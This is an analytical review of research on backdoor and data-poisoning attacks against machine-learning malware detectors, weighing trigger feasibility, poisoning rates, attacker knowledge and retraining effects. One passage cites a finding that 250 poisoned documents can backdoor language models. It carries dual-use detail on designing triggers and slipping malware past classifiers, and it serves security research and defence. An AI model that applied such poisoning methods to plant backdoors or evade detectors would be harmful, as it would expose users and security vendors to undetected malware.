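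The restrictions made little difference to the neural network. With 30 poisoned files, a restricted trigger reduced its accuracy on triggered malware to 0.018%. The restrictions mattered much more when the attacker also used a different type of model from the victim's. Triggers and poison prepared with a neural network had relatively little effect on a LightGBM classifier, even in tests with up to 6,000 poisoned files. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the way tree models build up if-then rules. Their most striking figures therefore apply to neural networks, while EMBER's default model is tree-based.

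Tian and colleagues rewrote 200 Windows programs and 200 Android apps, half of them benign and half malicious. They ran the rewritten files to see whether they still worked and scanned the benign ones with antivirus products. The paper does not report training a classifier on features recomputed from these files, or how a backdoored classifier labeled the rewritten malware. The near-zero accuracy was measured on feature vectors, and the rewritten files are separate evidence that programs with such triggers can exist. The accuracy result extends to the rewritten files only if the side effects of rewriting do not interfere with the backdoor.

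### The same attack on two datasets

Utomo and colleagues used the 17 editable features of EMBER's 2018 edition and 19 features of EMBER2024 that they judged feasible to change. They edited only feature vectors and tested only tree models. They trained the models on a fifth of each labelled training set, which was 120,000 files from the 2018 edition and 208,000 64-bit Windows files from EMBER2024. The table gives average attack success rates at a 1% poisoning rate for five of their eight ways of choosing trigger values.

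| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, random benign files | EMBER 2018, malware-like benign files | EMBER2024, random benign files | EMBER2024, malware-like benign files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 77.7% | 97.9% | 15.7% | 99.1% |
| Values with little influence on the clean model | 69.7% | 98.9% | 15.4% | 99.0% |
| Values that lean towards benign | 74.8% | 88.7% | 17.4% | 93.4% |
| Greedy choice of values that occur together | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% |
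| Values from representative benign files | 5.8% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 67.2% |

With randomly chosen benign files, the strongest triggers succeeded about 70 to 78% of the time on the older dataset and about 15 to 17% of the time on the newer one. A team that tested only one of these datasets could have described its results correctly, but it would have been wrong to generalise from them about how serious the threat is.

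The cause of the difference is hard to identify. The programs in EMBER2024 are several years newer, and the experiment used only 64-bit ones. The vectors are longer, the training set is larger and the list of editable features is different. Any of these could matter, and the experiment was not designed to separate them. The average of 77.7% for rare values has a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points over three runs, so the order of the top three triggers on the older data means very little. This variation is much too small to explain the gap between the datasets.

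Choosing different benign files to poison almost eliminated the gap for the strongest triggers. Utomo and colleagues took the idea from *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which proposed poisoning the benign programs that most resemble malware. These programs lie close to the boundary between the classes, where an extra clue helps the model most. Tian and colleagues make a similar argument for untypical benign files. With this change, the best triggers reached 98 to 99% on both datasets, but a standard filter found nearly all the files that carried them.

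The low figures for EMBER2024 therefore showed only that one version of the attack was weak on it, not that the newer dataset was safe. This supports looking for the worst case on vectors, because an experimenter who had tried only random files, or only one dataset, would have missed an attack that works on both. It also weakens any claim that a particular success rate measures the threat, since changing the benign files moved the result from 16% to 99% while the classifier, the poisoning rate and the method of choosing the trigger stayed the same.

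The restriction to feasible features also limits which features may change, but it doesn't ensure that each program could take the new values. In these experiments the trigger overwrites the existing values, even where the real program could not take the new ones, and leaves all other features unchanged. Nobody knows whether the scanners would still label the altered programs benign. This uncertainty may be greatest for the malware-like benign programs that make the attack succeed, because they might need little alteration before a scanner flags them.

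### Evidence from evasion

Research on evasion offers a more direct test of whether vectors can stand in for files. The test uses hardening, a defence in which the defender creates disguised malware, labels it malicious and retrains the model on it. If edited vectors are a good substitute for altered files, a model hardened on vectors should also resist evasion by real altered files.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, hardened each PDF malware detector in two ways, once with edited feature vectors and once with EvadeML, a search program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF and checks in a sandbox that the result is still malicious. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious PDFs and counted how many it failed to disguise. Dyrmishi and colleagues made a similar comparison for Windows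 malware, the network traffic of botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and text, measuring accuracy on examples from a realistic attack.

| Detector | No hardening | Hardened on edited vectors | Hardened on the realistic attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, structure of PDFs | 16% | 62% | 96% | Tong and colleagues |
| Hidost, structure of PDFs | 2% | 70% | 98% | Tong and colleagues |
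| PDFRate, content of PDFs | 2% | 100% | 96% | Tong and colleagues |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4 to 76.8% | 95.2% | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
| Botnet traffic, Neris dataset | 0% | 100% | 100% | Dyrmishi and colleagues |

Feature vectors were an excellent substitute in two of these cases, a partial substitute in two others, and useless for Windows malware. For text, the easier attack made spelling errors and the realistic one substituted synonyms. Examples from the easier attack gave partial protection. No general rule about feature space would have predicted this pattern. Even among PDF detectors, the outcome depended on whether the features described the document's structure or its content.

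The Windows result is the most relevant to EMBER and the least favourable to the view that vectors are enough. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried both unconstrained edits and edits that obeyed rules about the features, such as keeping the number of individual imports marked as present below the total number of imports. Hardening on the constrained vectors left the model slightly worse against real files than no hardening, and raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help. In the botnet experiment, by contrast, hardening on unconstrained vectors worked perfectly, even though none of them satisfied the rules for valid traffic.

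So obeying the rules was neither necessary nor sufficient. The result seems to have depended on whether the edited vectors moved in the same direction as the realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic but only 0.39 for Windows malware. The realistic Windows attack also moved malware much further from its starting point and regularly changed features of the imported functions, while the constrained attack changed almost nothing except byte counts.

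Tong and colleagues used a small amount of knowledge about real PDFs to make edited feature vectors a far better substitute for them. They identified "conserved features", which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the file's malicious function. SL2013 has eight among its 6,087 features, and Hidost has seven among its 961. Holding these features fixed in the edited vectors raised robustness against EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost.

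The same paper contains the best evidence in favour of vectors. Models hardened on EvadeML's real files resisted EvadeML but often failed against other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, adds features to evade detection, and in most cases it got past the file-hardened models every time. Models hardened on vectors, with the conserved features held fixed, stopped it every time. Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN on vectors rather than real files, reasoning that its additions would be easy to make in a PDF. But they found a similar weakness with an attack that hid malicious code inside real, benign PDFs. A real-file experiment covers only the edits that its tool can make, so a defender who relies on it may be unprepared for an attacker who makes other edits.

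Dyrmishi and colleagues suggested that future work could learn the constraints from realistic examples. Bostani (2025) develops such a method in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*. It learns constraints on malware feature vectors, and the defender uses them to detect and prepare for evasion. Bostani argues that generating feasible examples directly in feature space protects a classifier more efficiently and more broadly than altering programs one by one. On this account, vectors are a usable proxy only after someone has worked out which of them correspond to possible programs.

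### Why backdoors may be different

The evasion experiments tested whether edited vectors make good training examples for a defender. There are reasons to expect vectors to work better in backdoor experiments, which test whether a model will learn a trigger. The Windows vectors failed as a substitute for real files because the edits changed different features from the ones that changed in the files. A backdoor trigger specifies its features and values in advance, so if an attacker manages to build a file with the trigger, the file must match the edited vector on those features and can differ from it only in side effects.

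Backdoor attackers also have more freedom in choosing features. To evade a finished model, an attacker has to change whatever features that model relies on, which may be difficult in a working program. Tian and colleagues point out that a backdoor can use almost any sparsely populated feature, because training on the poisoned files makes the model rely on it. The attacker can therefore choose features that are easy to edit. That would explain why restricting the trigger to 16 features weakened the researchers' attack so little against the neural network.

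Other differences make experiments on feature vectors look less reliable. A backdoor also depends on benign programs that can carry the trigger and keep their labels, and the side effects of editing those programs enter the training data. Tong and colleagues' conserved features do not help here, because benign programs have no malicious function to protect.

Experiments on feature vectors can accurately measure how a classifier responds to a given set of poisoned data while providing little evidence of how often an attacker could produce that data. Evasion research cannot establish how much this limitation matters for backdoors. A direct test would train one model on edited vectors and another on features recomputed from edited files, then evaluate both on the same working malware.

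## The view that working files can carry the backdoor

According to this view, the need to keep programs working rules out most triggers but leaves some useful ones. An attacker can use a weaker trigger as long as it fits in a real file and gets enough malware past the detector. Severi and colleagues made this case in the second half of their study. They wrote a tool that sets chosen features in Windows programs, measured how well the attack worked with those features alone, and then tried similar attacks on PDF documents and Android apps.

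### From 2,351 features to 17

Severi and colleagues first discarded 2,316 of EMBER's 2,351 features, mainly because of hashing, which left 35. They then dropped features that depend on several others and ruled out values that stopped programs from running on current versions of Windows. One of these values belonged to software compiled for Windows 2.0.

The 17 remaining features make up 0.7% of the vector. Most are version numbers from the file's header or counts of items such as web addresses. The researchers wanted a tool that could handle almost any Windows program, so someone working on a single program might be able to set more features.

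Even a trigger made from these features does not fit every program. Severi and colleagues tried to add the trigger designed for the tree model to 100 benign programs and failed with 25, usually because the program was already larger than the size the trigger required. An attacker can discard such programs or use a weaker trigger that fits nearly all of them.

An attacker can easily discard files when poisoning the training data. The attack needs only 6,000 of EMBER's 300,000 benign training files, so losing a quarter of the total would still leave more than enough. Choosing feature values that are easier to set may also leave more programs working. Tian and colleagues did not inflate files to a target size, and 84.5% of their altered programs kept working, compared with 58.3% for Severi and colleagues, according to Tian and colleagues' count.

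### What the restriction cost

In Severi and colleagues' tables, restricting the trigger to the 17 editable features appears to weaken the attack much more than they say. They describe its effectiveness as "slightly decreased". The best-known unrestricted result, accuracy below 3%, comes from an eight-feature trigger, so it is a poor comparison for a 17-feature one. The paper's appendix gives unrestricted results for other trigger sizes, and a table about defences gives the restricted results before any defence. The figures below are accuracy on triggered malware with 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set.

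| Model | Trigger values | Any 4 features | Any 16 features | 17 editable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM trees | Rare values | 30.9% | 0.17% | 59.4% |
| LightGBM trees | Values with little influence on the clean model | 40.3% | 0.02% | 55.8% |
| LightGBM trees | Greedy choice of values that occur together | 54.3% | 0.06% | 83.2% |
| Neural network | Rare values | not given | 33.5% | 41.0% |
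| Neural network | Values with little influence on the clean model | not given | 36.8% | 83.4% |
| Neural network | Greedy choice of values that occur together | not given | 11.1% | 84.6% |

The tree model detected less than 0.2% of triggered malware when the trigger used 16 freely chosen features, but still detected 56 to 83% when it used the 17 editable features. Under every strategy, the trigger made of editable features was weaker than one with four freely chosen features. "Slightly" fairly describes only one row in the table, the neural network attacked with rare values.

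The phrase accompanies a chart, and the chart and the table may come from different runs. Severi and colleagues also say that the restricted attack on the tree model with 2% poisoning was comparable to the unrestricted attack with 1%. Whether that is plausible depends on the size of the unrestricted trigger. With an unrestricted four-feature trigger, doubling the poison from 1% to 2% cut accuracy under attack from 40% to 20%. If accuracy under the restricted attack also halved, it would fall from 56% to 28%. That is close to the 24% for an eight-feature greedy trigger, but far from the 0.02% for the best 16-feature one.

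The restricted attack is still serious, and a security company would regard its results under any of the three strategies as a major failure. The clean tree model misses fewer than 2% of ordinary malicious files. After the attack, it misses 41 to 44% of triggered malware under the two more conspicuous strategies and 17% under the greedy one, whose triggers are the hardest to notice.

The size of the loss fits the researchers' view that poison works best where ordinary files are scarce or the model has little evidence. An attacker limited to 17 features has far fewer chances to find such places than one who can choose among thousands. The greedy strategy probably suffers most on the tree model because it picks common values, where the most ordinary files counteract the poison.

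Utomo and colleagues used the same three strategies on tree models with similar lists of editable features, also at 1% poisoning. With randomly chosen benign files, all three attacks on EMBER's 2018 edition were stronger than those in the table above, while those on EMBER2024 were weaker. With the rare-value strategy, accuracy on triggered malware fell to about 22% on the older dataset and 84% on the newer one.

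EMBER contains no programs, so Severi and colleagues almost certainly measured the restricted attack on edited vectors and used their tool only on a sample of real files. Their figures therefore reflect the effect of losing features but not the side effects of editing files. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RAMP* that triggers designed on vectors may become less effective in working executables.

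### Attackers who cannot inspect the model

In the experiments above, the attacker computed SHAP values from the model under attack. Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no access to that model and designs the trigger on a substitute. They used the neural network and the tree model as substitutes for each other. With a free choice of 16 features and 1% poisoning, a trigger designed on the neural network reduced the tree model's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82%. When they limited the trigger to the editable features, average accuracy was 54.5% for the tree model and 56.8% for the neural network.

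In a separate black-box test, the attacker could query the tree model but not inspect it, and estimated the SHAP values from its outputs. By using low-influence values and poisoning 1% of the training data, the attacker reduced accuracy to 44.6%. Severi and colleagues consider this comparable to what an attacker with full access can achieve.

These results do not fit well with the table. There, an attacker who used the same strategy at the same poisoning rate and could inspect the model reduced accuracy to 55.8%, so the less informed attacker did 11 points better. The substitute-model results have a similar problem. The researchers used the greedy strategy against the tree model and low-influence values against the neural network. In the table, each of these left accuracy at about 83% when the attacker had full access to the model, yet the attackers working from a substitute reduced it to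 about 55% and 57%.

The paper does not state the poisoning rate behind the substitute-model averages, so a higher rate could explain them. A higher rate cannot explain the black-box result, but variation between runs might. Utomo and colleagues found a standard deviation of about six percentage points for low-influence values over three runs, so the individual figures are too uncertain to rank the three attackers. They do suggest that losing access to the model weakens the attack much less than losing most of the features.

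### PDF documents and Android apps

The PDF experiment came closer to a full test on files. Severi and colleagues edited actual documents from the Contagio collection and then recomputed each document's features, so the results include side effects of the edits. Poisoning 1.5% of the training set reduced accuracy on triggered malware to 21%. The editing tool came from earlier research on evasion and had faults that prevented them from applying the trigger consistently. They had to drop five of the 35 features the tool was supposed to control and use only the documents it had altered correctly.

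A PDF attacker can edit 35 of the classifier's 135 features, a much larger share than a Windows attacker can edit. This may be why the attack remained so effective, although the two experiments also used different models and datasets. Tian and colleagues later attacked PDF classifiers with 16 of the 35 features, and their method outperformed the earlier triggers against a neural network. When they transferred the attack to a random forest, which combines many decision trees, their way of choosing benign files still helped, but their triggers had no particular advantage. They had the same difficulty with tree models on Windows.

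On Android, Severi and colleagues only added entries to the app's manifest. This does not change the app's code, so it is unlikely to break the app. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the classifier still detected 43% of triggered malware. The attack was weaker than the one on PDFs despite using more poison, as one would expect if the researchers gave up stronger triggers for ones that nearly every app could carry. Pierazzi and colleagues' objection that a defender can remove manifest entries the code never uses also applies here.

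Tian and colleagues' Android trigger contains 16 declared components. Adding them would raise an average app in the reduced feature set from 41 features to 57, and about a quarter of apps already have more than that. In contrast to the Windows results, an attack they prepared with a neural network and a separate set of apps transferred well to a support vector machine, the type of model the original Drebin used. They measured these results on feature vectors, but they also altered 200 apps, all of which still worked.

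### Hiding a chosen piece of malware

Severi and colleagues wanted a trigger that would work in many malicious programs. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) starts from one malicious program that the attacker wants to protect. The attacker chooses the benign files whose feature vectors are closest to that program's, then adds the same trigger to those files and to the malware. The trigger has no function in any of the programs. Because the researchers chose it for being harmless rather than influential, they expected to need more poisoned files.

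The attacker in this design has no control over labels, so Tian and colleagues count the design among the clean-label attacks. The attacker submits benign files to public collections such as VirusTotal, or contributes the trigger to a shared code library so that other people's software carries it. The design assumes that whoever labels the altered files will still judge them benign, but Shapira and colleagues report no scan that would confirm this.

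They tested the attack on 100 programs from each of 234 malware families, for a total of 23,400 programs. Avoiding detection completely took an average poisoning rate of 8.7% for a LightGBM model and 7.5% for a neural network. On EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, those rates correspond to about 52,000 and 45,000 poisoned files. Overall accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points in both cases. To reduce detection to 50%, the attacker needed around 4%. (The paper does not explain what a detection rate of 50% means for a single program, which a model either flags or misses.)

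These rates would be hard to reach outside an experiment. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success against a commercial product would take a few million files. They suggest that an attacker could submit the files through a botnet, and that large companies and nation states have the means to do so. They propose the shared library as a way to reach that scale, but an attacker who uses it can't choose the benign files. Randomly chosen files still worked in their tests, though less well.

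The paper also describes an "end-to-end" validation with real malware. Shapira and colleagues obtained several copies of WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017, and confirmed that the clean models detected them. They then poisoned the models at a rate of 8% and added the trigger to the WannaCry files. The poisoned models missed the altered files, and overall accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point.

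This test goes further than most because the classifier received features extracted from malware files that the researchers had altered. The researchers argue that their additions leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but they do not report running the altered WannaCry files. They also do not say where they got benign programs to alter. Since EMBER supplies only vectors, they probably edited the benign examples as vectors, in which case the malware examples were the only ones altered as files.

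Shapira and colleagues criticise Severi and colleagues for assuming an "adjustable feature space", in which the attacker can set features at will. They report that their own attack performs 16% better at 4% poisoning under realistic conditions. The criticism is fair for the unrestricted experiments but not for the 17-feature experiments, which restricted the attacker. The claimed advantage is also hard to reconcile with the published results. Shapira and colleagues needed about 4% poisoning to reduce detection to 50%, while the restricted attack on the tree model reduced it to 56% with 1%.

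### The argument from a determined attacker

Severi and colleagues think that their restricted results understate the danger. Their tool had to work on ordinary benign and malicious programs that other people had written, whereas an advanced attacker could write new software with the trigger's values in mind. They also consider their tool well within the reach of a determined attacker, who could reuse it for many triggers. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that an advanced attacker could design software to modify more features than they did.

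Neither group tested this argument, so the support for it is indirect. Their tools show that a skilled team can set a small number of features in many Windows programs, but not that anyone can set many more. An attacker would gain a lot from wider control, since accuracy on the tree model falls from 56% to almost zero when triggers are unrestricted. But most of the additional features are hashed. Someone writing a program from scratch can choose which functions it imports, but none of these experiments shows how much control that gives over hashed features.

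There is better evidence that an attacker could do more with the features already on the list. Tian and colleagues reduced a neural network's accuracy on triggered malware to 0.018% with 16 editable features and 30 poisoned files. Severi and colleagues had reduced a similar network's accuracy to only 41 to 85% with 17 features and 6,000 poisoned files. For tree models, Utomo and colleagues achieved success rates of 98 to 99% by poisoning malware-like benign files, and still achieved about 93% on both EMBER datasets with values from the 95th percentile of each feature's range.

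These gains came from better choices of trigger values and benign files, without a better editing tool. They suggest that an attacker can do better with those features than the restricted results of Severi and colleagues show. However, all of the gains come from edited vectors, and the largest applies to a neural network, not a tree model.

Writing new software for the training set would avoid the problem of programs that are already too large or have too many sections, but the attacker would have to produce thousands of new programs that scanners label benign. The experiments used existing benign programs, and none of these studies tested how scanners would treat thousands of purpose-built ones. On the malware side, writing new software would help an attacker who can plan a malicious program's features from the beginning. An attacker who has only a finished executable has to rely on the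 kind of editing that Severi and colleagues tested.

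## The view that the assumed attacker is unrealistic

An attacker who has built a working file with a trigger still has to get it, and usually thousands like it, into a company's training data. Sceptics doubt that many attackers could do this, or would bother when easier methods work. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue along these lines in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Gradients measure how a model's output changes when each input changes slightly, and many published attacks depend on them. Two members of the group contributed to the research they criticise, Anderson as co-creator of EMBER and Pierazzi as leader of the study of problem-space attacks.

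They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from inputs of this kind. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

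All of this concerns evasion. A backdoored detector would classify triggered files with high confidence, so a search through its low-confidence cases would probably miss them. The researchers also concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. But their argument about costs applies at least as well to poisoning.

### Cheaper ways past a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues treat cybercrime as a business in which attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Research papers rarely measure that cost. Four leading security conferences published 1,549 papers from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and only three of the 88 gave a cost in money. Evasion papers usually count the attacker's queries to the model instead. In a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the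 third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

Backdoor papers measure the attacker's effort by the number of poisoned files, which leaves out much of what the attack requires. The attacker also needs a tool for editing programs and a supply of benign programs, and then has to wait for the company to retrain its model without knowing when that will happen or whether the training data will include the poisoned files.

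In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point to an easier option. (Raff also led the work on MalConv.) Malware authors can use packing, in which widely available software disguises a program's contents, and they need no machine learning to do it. The paper defines the risk from an attack as

$$\text{risk}=p\times c,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the attack and $c$ is what it would cost the victim. For poisoning, Raff and colleagues set $p$ close to zero however much the attacker knows, so the risk is close to zero even when $c$ is large.

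That value of $p$ is their judgement about an average company, not a measurement. They make exceptions for governments, targets that offer an attacker a high reward, and companies whose models become part of their customers' systems. An antivirus company seems to belong in the last group, since one poisoned model would reach all its customers.

A backdoor may be worth the extra initial effort, because one trigger can protect many pieces of malware. But Apruzzese and colleagues quote a remark that the real expense of an attack is in building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks". All the files protected by a reused trigger share the same pattern, so an analyst who identifies it can write a signature that catches every one of them.

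Fooling the classifier may not be enough either. Facebook's spam detector, another of the group's case studies, has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past them all. Antivirus products also have several layers. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle*, classifiers and hand-written rules often come first and pass difficult cases to slower analysis. This could help the attacker, because a file that a backdoored model confidently classifies as benign might never reach the slower analysis.

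### Knowledge of the features and the model

Severi and colleagues define five attackers, from one who can tamper freely with the training data to one who can change only certain features. None of the five controls the labels, but all of them know at least something about the feature set. But Carlini (2021), a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine learning, suggested in a talk that an outsider can hardly ever query a real malware detector, and knows neither how it computes its features nor what type of model it uses. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes much the same point about systems that detect network intrusions.

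The term "black-box" can hide how much an attacker is assumed to know. Apruzzese and colleagues found it used in one paper for an attacker with no substitute data and in another for an attacker who already had models trained for the same task. The black-box attacker of Severi and colleagues could query the tree model and had some knowledge of its features, and so knew much more than Carlini's outsider.

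But anyone can buy an antivirus product and take it apart. Raff and colleagues describe how outsiders did this with a product from Cylance. The outsiders worked out which strings its list of trusted software contained and added those strings to malware, which the product then classified as benign.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a similar case from the antivirus company Kaspersky. Some detectors compute features on the user's computer and send them to the company's servers, where the model runs. Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's models in this setting without access to the model. Most of their modified malware evaded detection, and they concluded that knowing the features was enough for the attack.

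Both cases are evasion attacks, but a poisoner could use the same knowledge to choose a trigger. An attacker who cannot inspect the model can design the trigger on a substitute model, and doing so weakened Severi and colleagues' attack relatively little. Not knowing the features would be a more serious handicap, but the Cylance case suggests that skilled outsiders can learn a good deal about how a product classifies files.

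### Access to the training data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% described the conditions that backdoor research normally assumes, in which an outsider can both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model.

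In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers that the survey considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Only an estimated 11% of the survey's respondents took that proportion of their data from public sources, and 30% took none.

These figures are a poor guide to malware classifiers. Fewer than one in seven respondents worked for a cybersecurity company, and a company that trains on files from VirusTotal in effect opens part of its training data to anyone who uploads a file. Grosse and colleagues recognise the general problem, noting that at least 42% of the respondents who called their training data inaccessible took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it first. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, argues more broadly that poisoning exploits ordinary ways of developing AI, whereas classic cyber operations usually need access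 to protected systems.

The survey's criticism about the quantity of poisoned data is also weaker here, because most of the malware experiments described above poisoned 2% of the training set or less. Shapira and colleagues needed around 8% to hide a chosen program completely, which is much closer to the amounts used in the papers that the survey criticises.

### One per cent of a vendor's training set

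A small percentage can be a large number of files. One per cent of EMBER's training set is 6,000 files. Severi and colleagues put security companies' training sets at tens to hundreds of millions of files, and 1% of that is between 100,000 and several million. The table shows how many files three poisoning rates amount to in training sets of different sizes. The lowest rate is the one Tian and colleagues used against a neural network, and the highest is roughly what Shapira and colleagues needed to cut detection to 50%.

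| Poisoning rate | EMBER, 600,000 files | 10 million files | 100 million files | 500 million files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 30 | 500 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 4% | 24,000 | 400,000 | 4 million | 20 million |

With an automatic tool, one person could plausibly alter 6,000 programs. A million programs is more than three times the number of benign programs in EMBER's training set, and the attacker would have to find, alter and upload them without anyone noticing the surge. At the lowest rate, a small group could still carry out the attack even on the largest training set.

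These calculations assume that the attacker needs the same share of a large training set as of a small one. None of the malware experiments described so far tests that assumption. In the EMBER experiments, the training set stays the same size while the amount of poison varies, so the number of poisoned files and their share rise together. For example, 1,500 files are 0.25% of the training set and 6,000 are 1%. To separate the two, an experiment would have to add the same poisoned files to training sets of very different sizes.

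Whether an attacker needs more poisoned files for a larger training set may depend on the trigger, because poisoned files compete with the ordinary files near them in feature space, as Severi and colleagues describe it. Suppose one malicious file in 1,000 happens to have the trigger's values. EMBER's 300,000 malicious training files would include 300 of these, and 6,000 poisoned files would easily outnumber them. A training set with 30 million malicious files would include 30,000, and the attacker would need 100 times as many poisoned files to keep the same advantage. But if no ordinary malware has those values, the poisoned files have no direct competition in a training set of any size, and a fixed number of them might be enough.

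The type of model may matter too. LightGBM makes a limited number of splits in the data and places each where it reduces the error most. As the training set grows, a fixed group of poisoned files accounts for less of the total error, so the model may never make a split for them.

Research on language models provides some evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those models are neural networks that learn from text, so the result may not hold for decision trees that learn from file features. But it shows that multiplying a laboratory percentage by the size of a company's training set can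 greatly overestimate the attacker's work.

### The mix of malicious and benign files

Other criticisms concern the datasets. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a 2022 study led by Daniel Arp of the Drebin project, lists unrepresentative samples and unrealistic threat models among ten common pitfalls. *TESSERACT*, a 2019 framework for testing malware classifiers, focuses on spatial bias, which comes from an unrealistic ratio of malicious to benign files, and temporal bias, which comes from ignoring the files' dates.

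EMBER's labelled training files are half malicious and half benign, while most software that people install is benign. If a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign files, a test on 500 malicious and 500 benign files produces 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. With 100 malicious and 900 benign files, it produces 90 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so only 91% are correct.

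The ratio of malicious to benign files in the test set does not distort a backdoor's attack success rate, because experimenters calculate that rate on triggered malware alone. The ratio in the training set could change the result, though perhaps in the attacker's favour. A clean-label attacker poisons only benign files, and malicious files that happen to have the trigger's values weaken the association between the trigger and the benign label. If only a tenth of the training files are malicious, fewer of them will have this effect.

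Some experiments use a more realistic mix of benign and malicious apps. *Jigsaw Puzzle* uses a collection of 134,759 benign Android apps and 14,775 malicious ones, so malware makes up about 10%. The backdoor worked on that collection, which is good evidence that the attack does not depend on balanced data.

### Files from the future

Temporal bias arises when an experimenter pools several years of files and splits them at random into training and test sets. The model then trains on some files that are newer than files it is tested on, which no company can do. It may have learned from a malware family that would have been new to a real product, so its detection rate looks better than it should.

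The attacker in a backdoor experiment can gain the same advantage. A real attacker chooses a trigger, submits the poisoned files, waits for the company to retrain and only then releases the malware. Many of the EMBER features that Severi and colleagues could edit are version numbers. A version that is rare when the attacker designs the trigger may be common a year later, once developers have adopted it. Ordinary malware with the same value would then weaken the association the attacker wants. An attacker who chooses values from a random sample of the whole period already knows how common each one will become.

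EMBER2024 makes the problem easy to avoid because it reserves the last twelve weeks of files for testing. *Jigsaw Puzzle* includes a test over a longer period, and the trigger still worked for several years on newer malware from the protected families. Changes in malware over time therefore do not necessarily disable a trigger. Whether a backdoor also survives changes to the model is a separate question.

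### Retraining after the attack

The EMBER experiments test a model straight after it has trained on the poison. A company that retrains regularly will go on adding files, and most of them will be clean. If $m$ poisoned files enter a training set of $N$ files and each later round adds $n$ clean ones, the poisoning rate after $k$ more rounds is

$$r_k=\frac{m}{N+kn}.$$

If a set of 600,000 files contains 6,000 poisoned ones and each round adds another 600,000 clean files, the poisoned share falls from 1% to 0.2% after four rounds. If the company discards old files, the poisoned ones eventually disappear from the set.

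How quickly retraining would weaken the backdoor depends on whether the attack needs a certain share of the training files to be poisoned or only a certain number. That question is unanswered. If a fixed number is enough, dilution would barely weaken the attack until the company discarded the poisoned files. The attacker can also submit more poisoned files before each round of retraining.

A successful attack may also stop working once the model is retrained. After another layer of the product or another company's scanner catches the triggered malware, scanners will start to label it malicious. The next training set may then contain both malware and benign files with the trigger, and the model would learn that the trigger no longer reliably indicates benign software. Raff and colleagues add that a company can go back to a version of its data from before the attack, if it discovers the attack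 and knows when it began.

A backdoor may therefore not last long, but a criminal might need it for only one campaign between two rounds of retraining. An attacker who wants lasting access would have to keep the poison in the training data and use the trigger sparingly. Both strategies are possible, but harder than they would appear in an experiment with one round of training.

### From submission to training set

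Each company that receives files from VirusTotal decides which ones to use for training, so an uploaded file does not automatically become a training example. Severi and colleagues, two of whom worked at the security company FireEye at the time, say that the volume of files makes screening very laborious. *Jigsaw Puzzle* names two other sources of files: antivirus software on customers' computers, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers.

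Much less is known about how companies select files from these sources. Grosse and colleagues say they do not know what quality checks companies apply to public data. These checks could determine whether the attack is possible. A company that trains only on benign programs found on thousands of customers' machines would exclude nearly everything an unknown attacker uploads, while a company that requires only a clean scan would accept those files. EMBER2024 requires a clean scan after at least 30 days, which would delay the attacker but not exclude a harmless program with a trigger in it.

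One incident shows that a stranger's files can reach security companies. Researchers at McAfee discovered that someone had used an automatic tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants, which then appeared on VirusTotal. Some of the variants could not run, but several companies still classified them as the same ransomware family. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that took the case from ATLAS, lists it under "Ingest Poisoning". An early write-up for the catalogue, *added VirusTotal case-study*, goes further and says the variants poisoned the data behind the companies' models.

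The incident is good evidence that antivirus companies will label files from an unknown source, and that their labels can be wrong, since they labeled the files malicious and a program that cannot run poses little threat. It is weak evidence for a backdoor, because a clean-label attacker needs files labeled benign, and neither account describes a trigger or any malware that escaped detection because of the variants.

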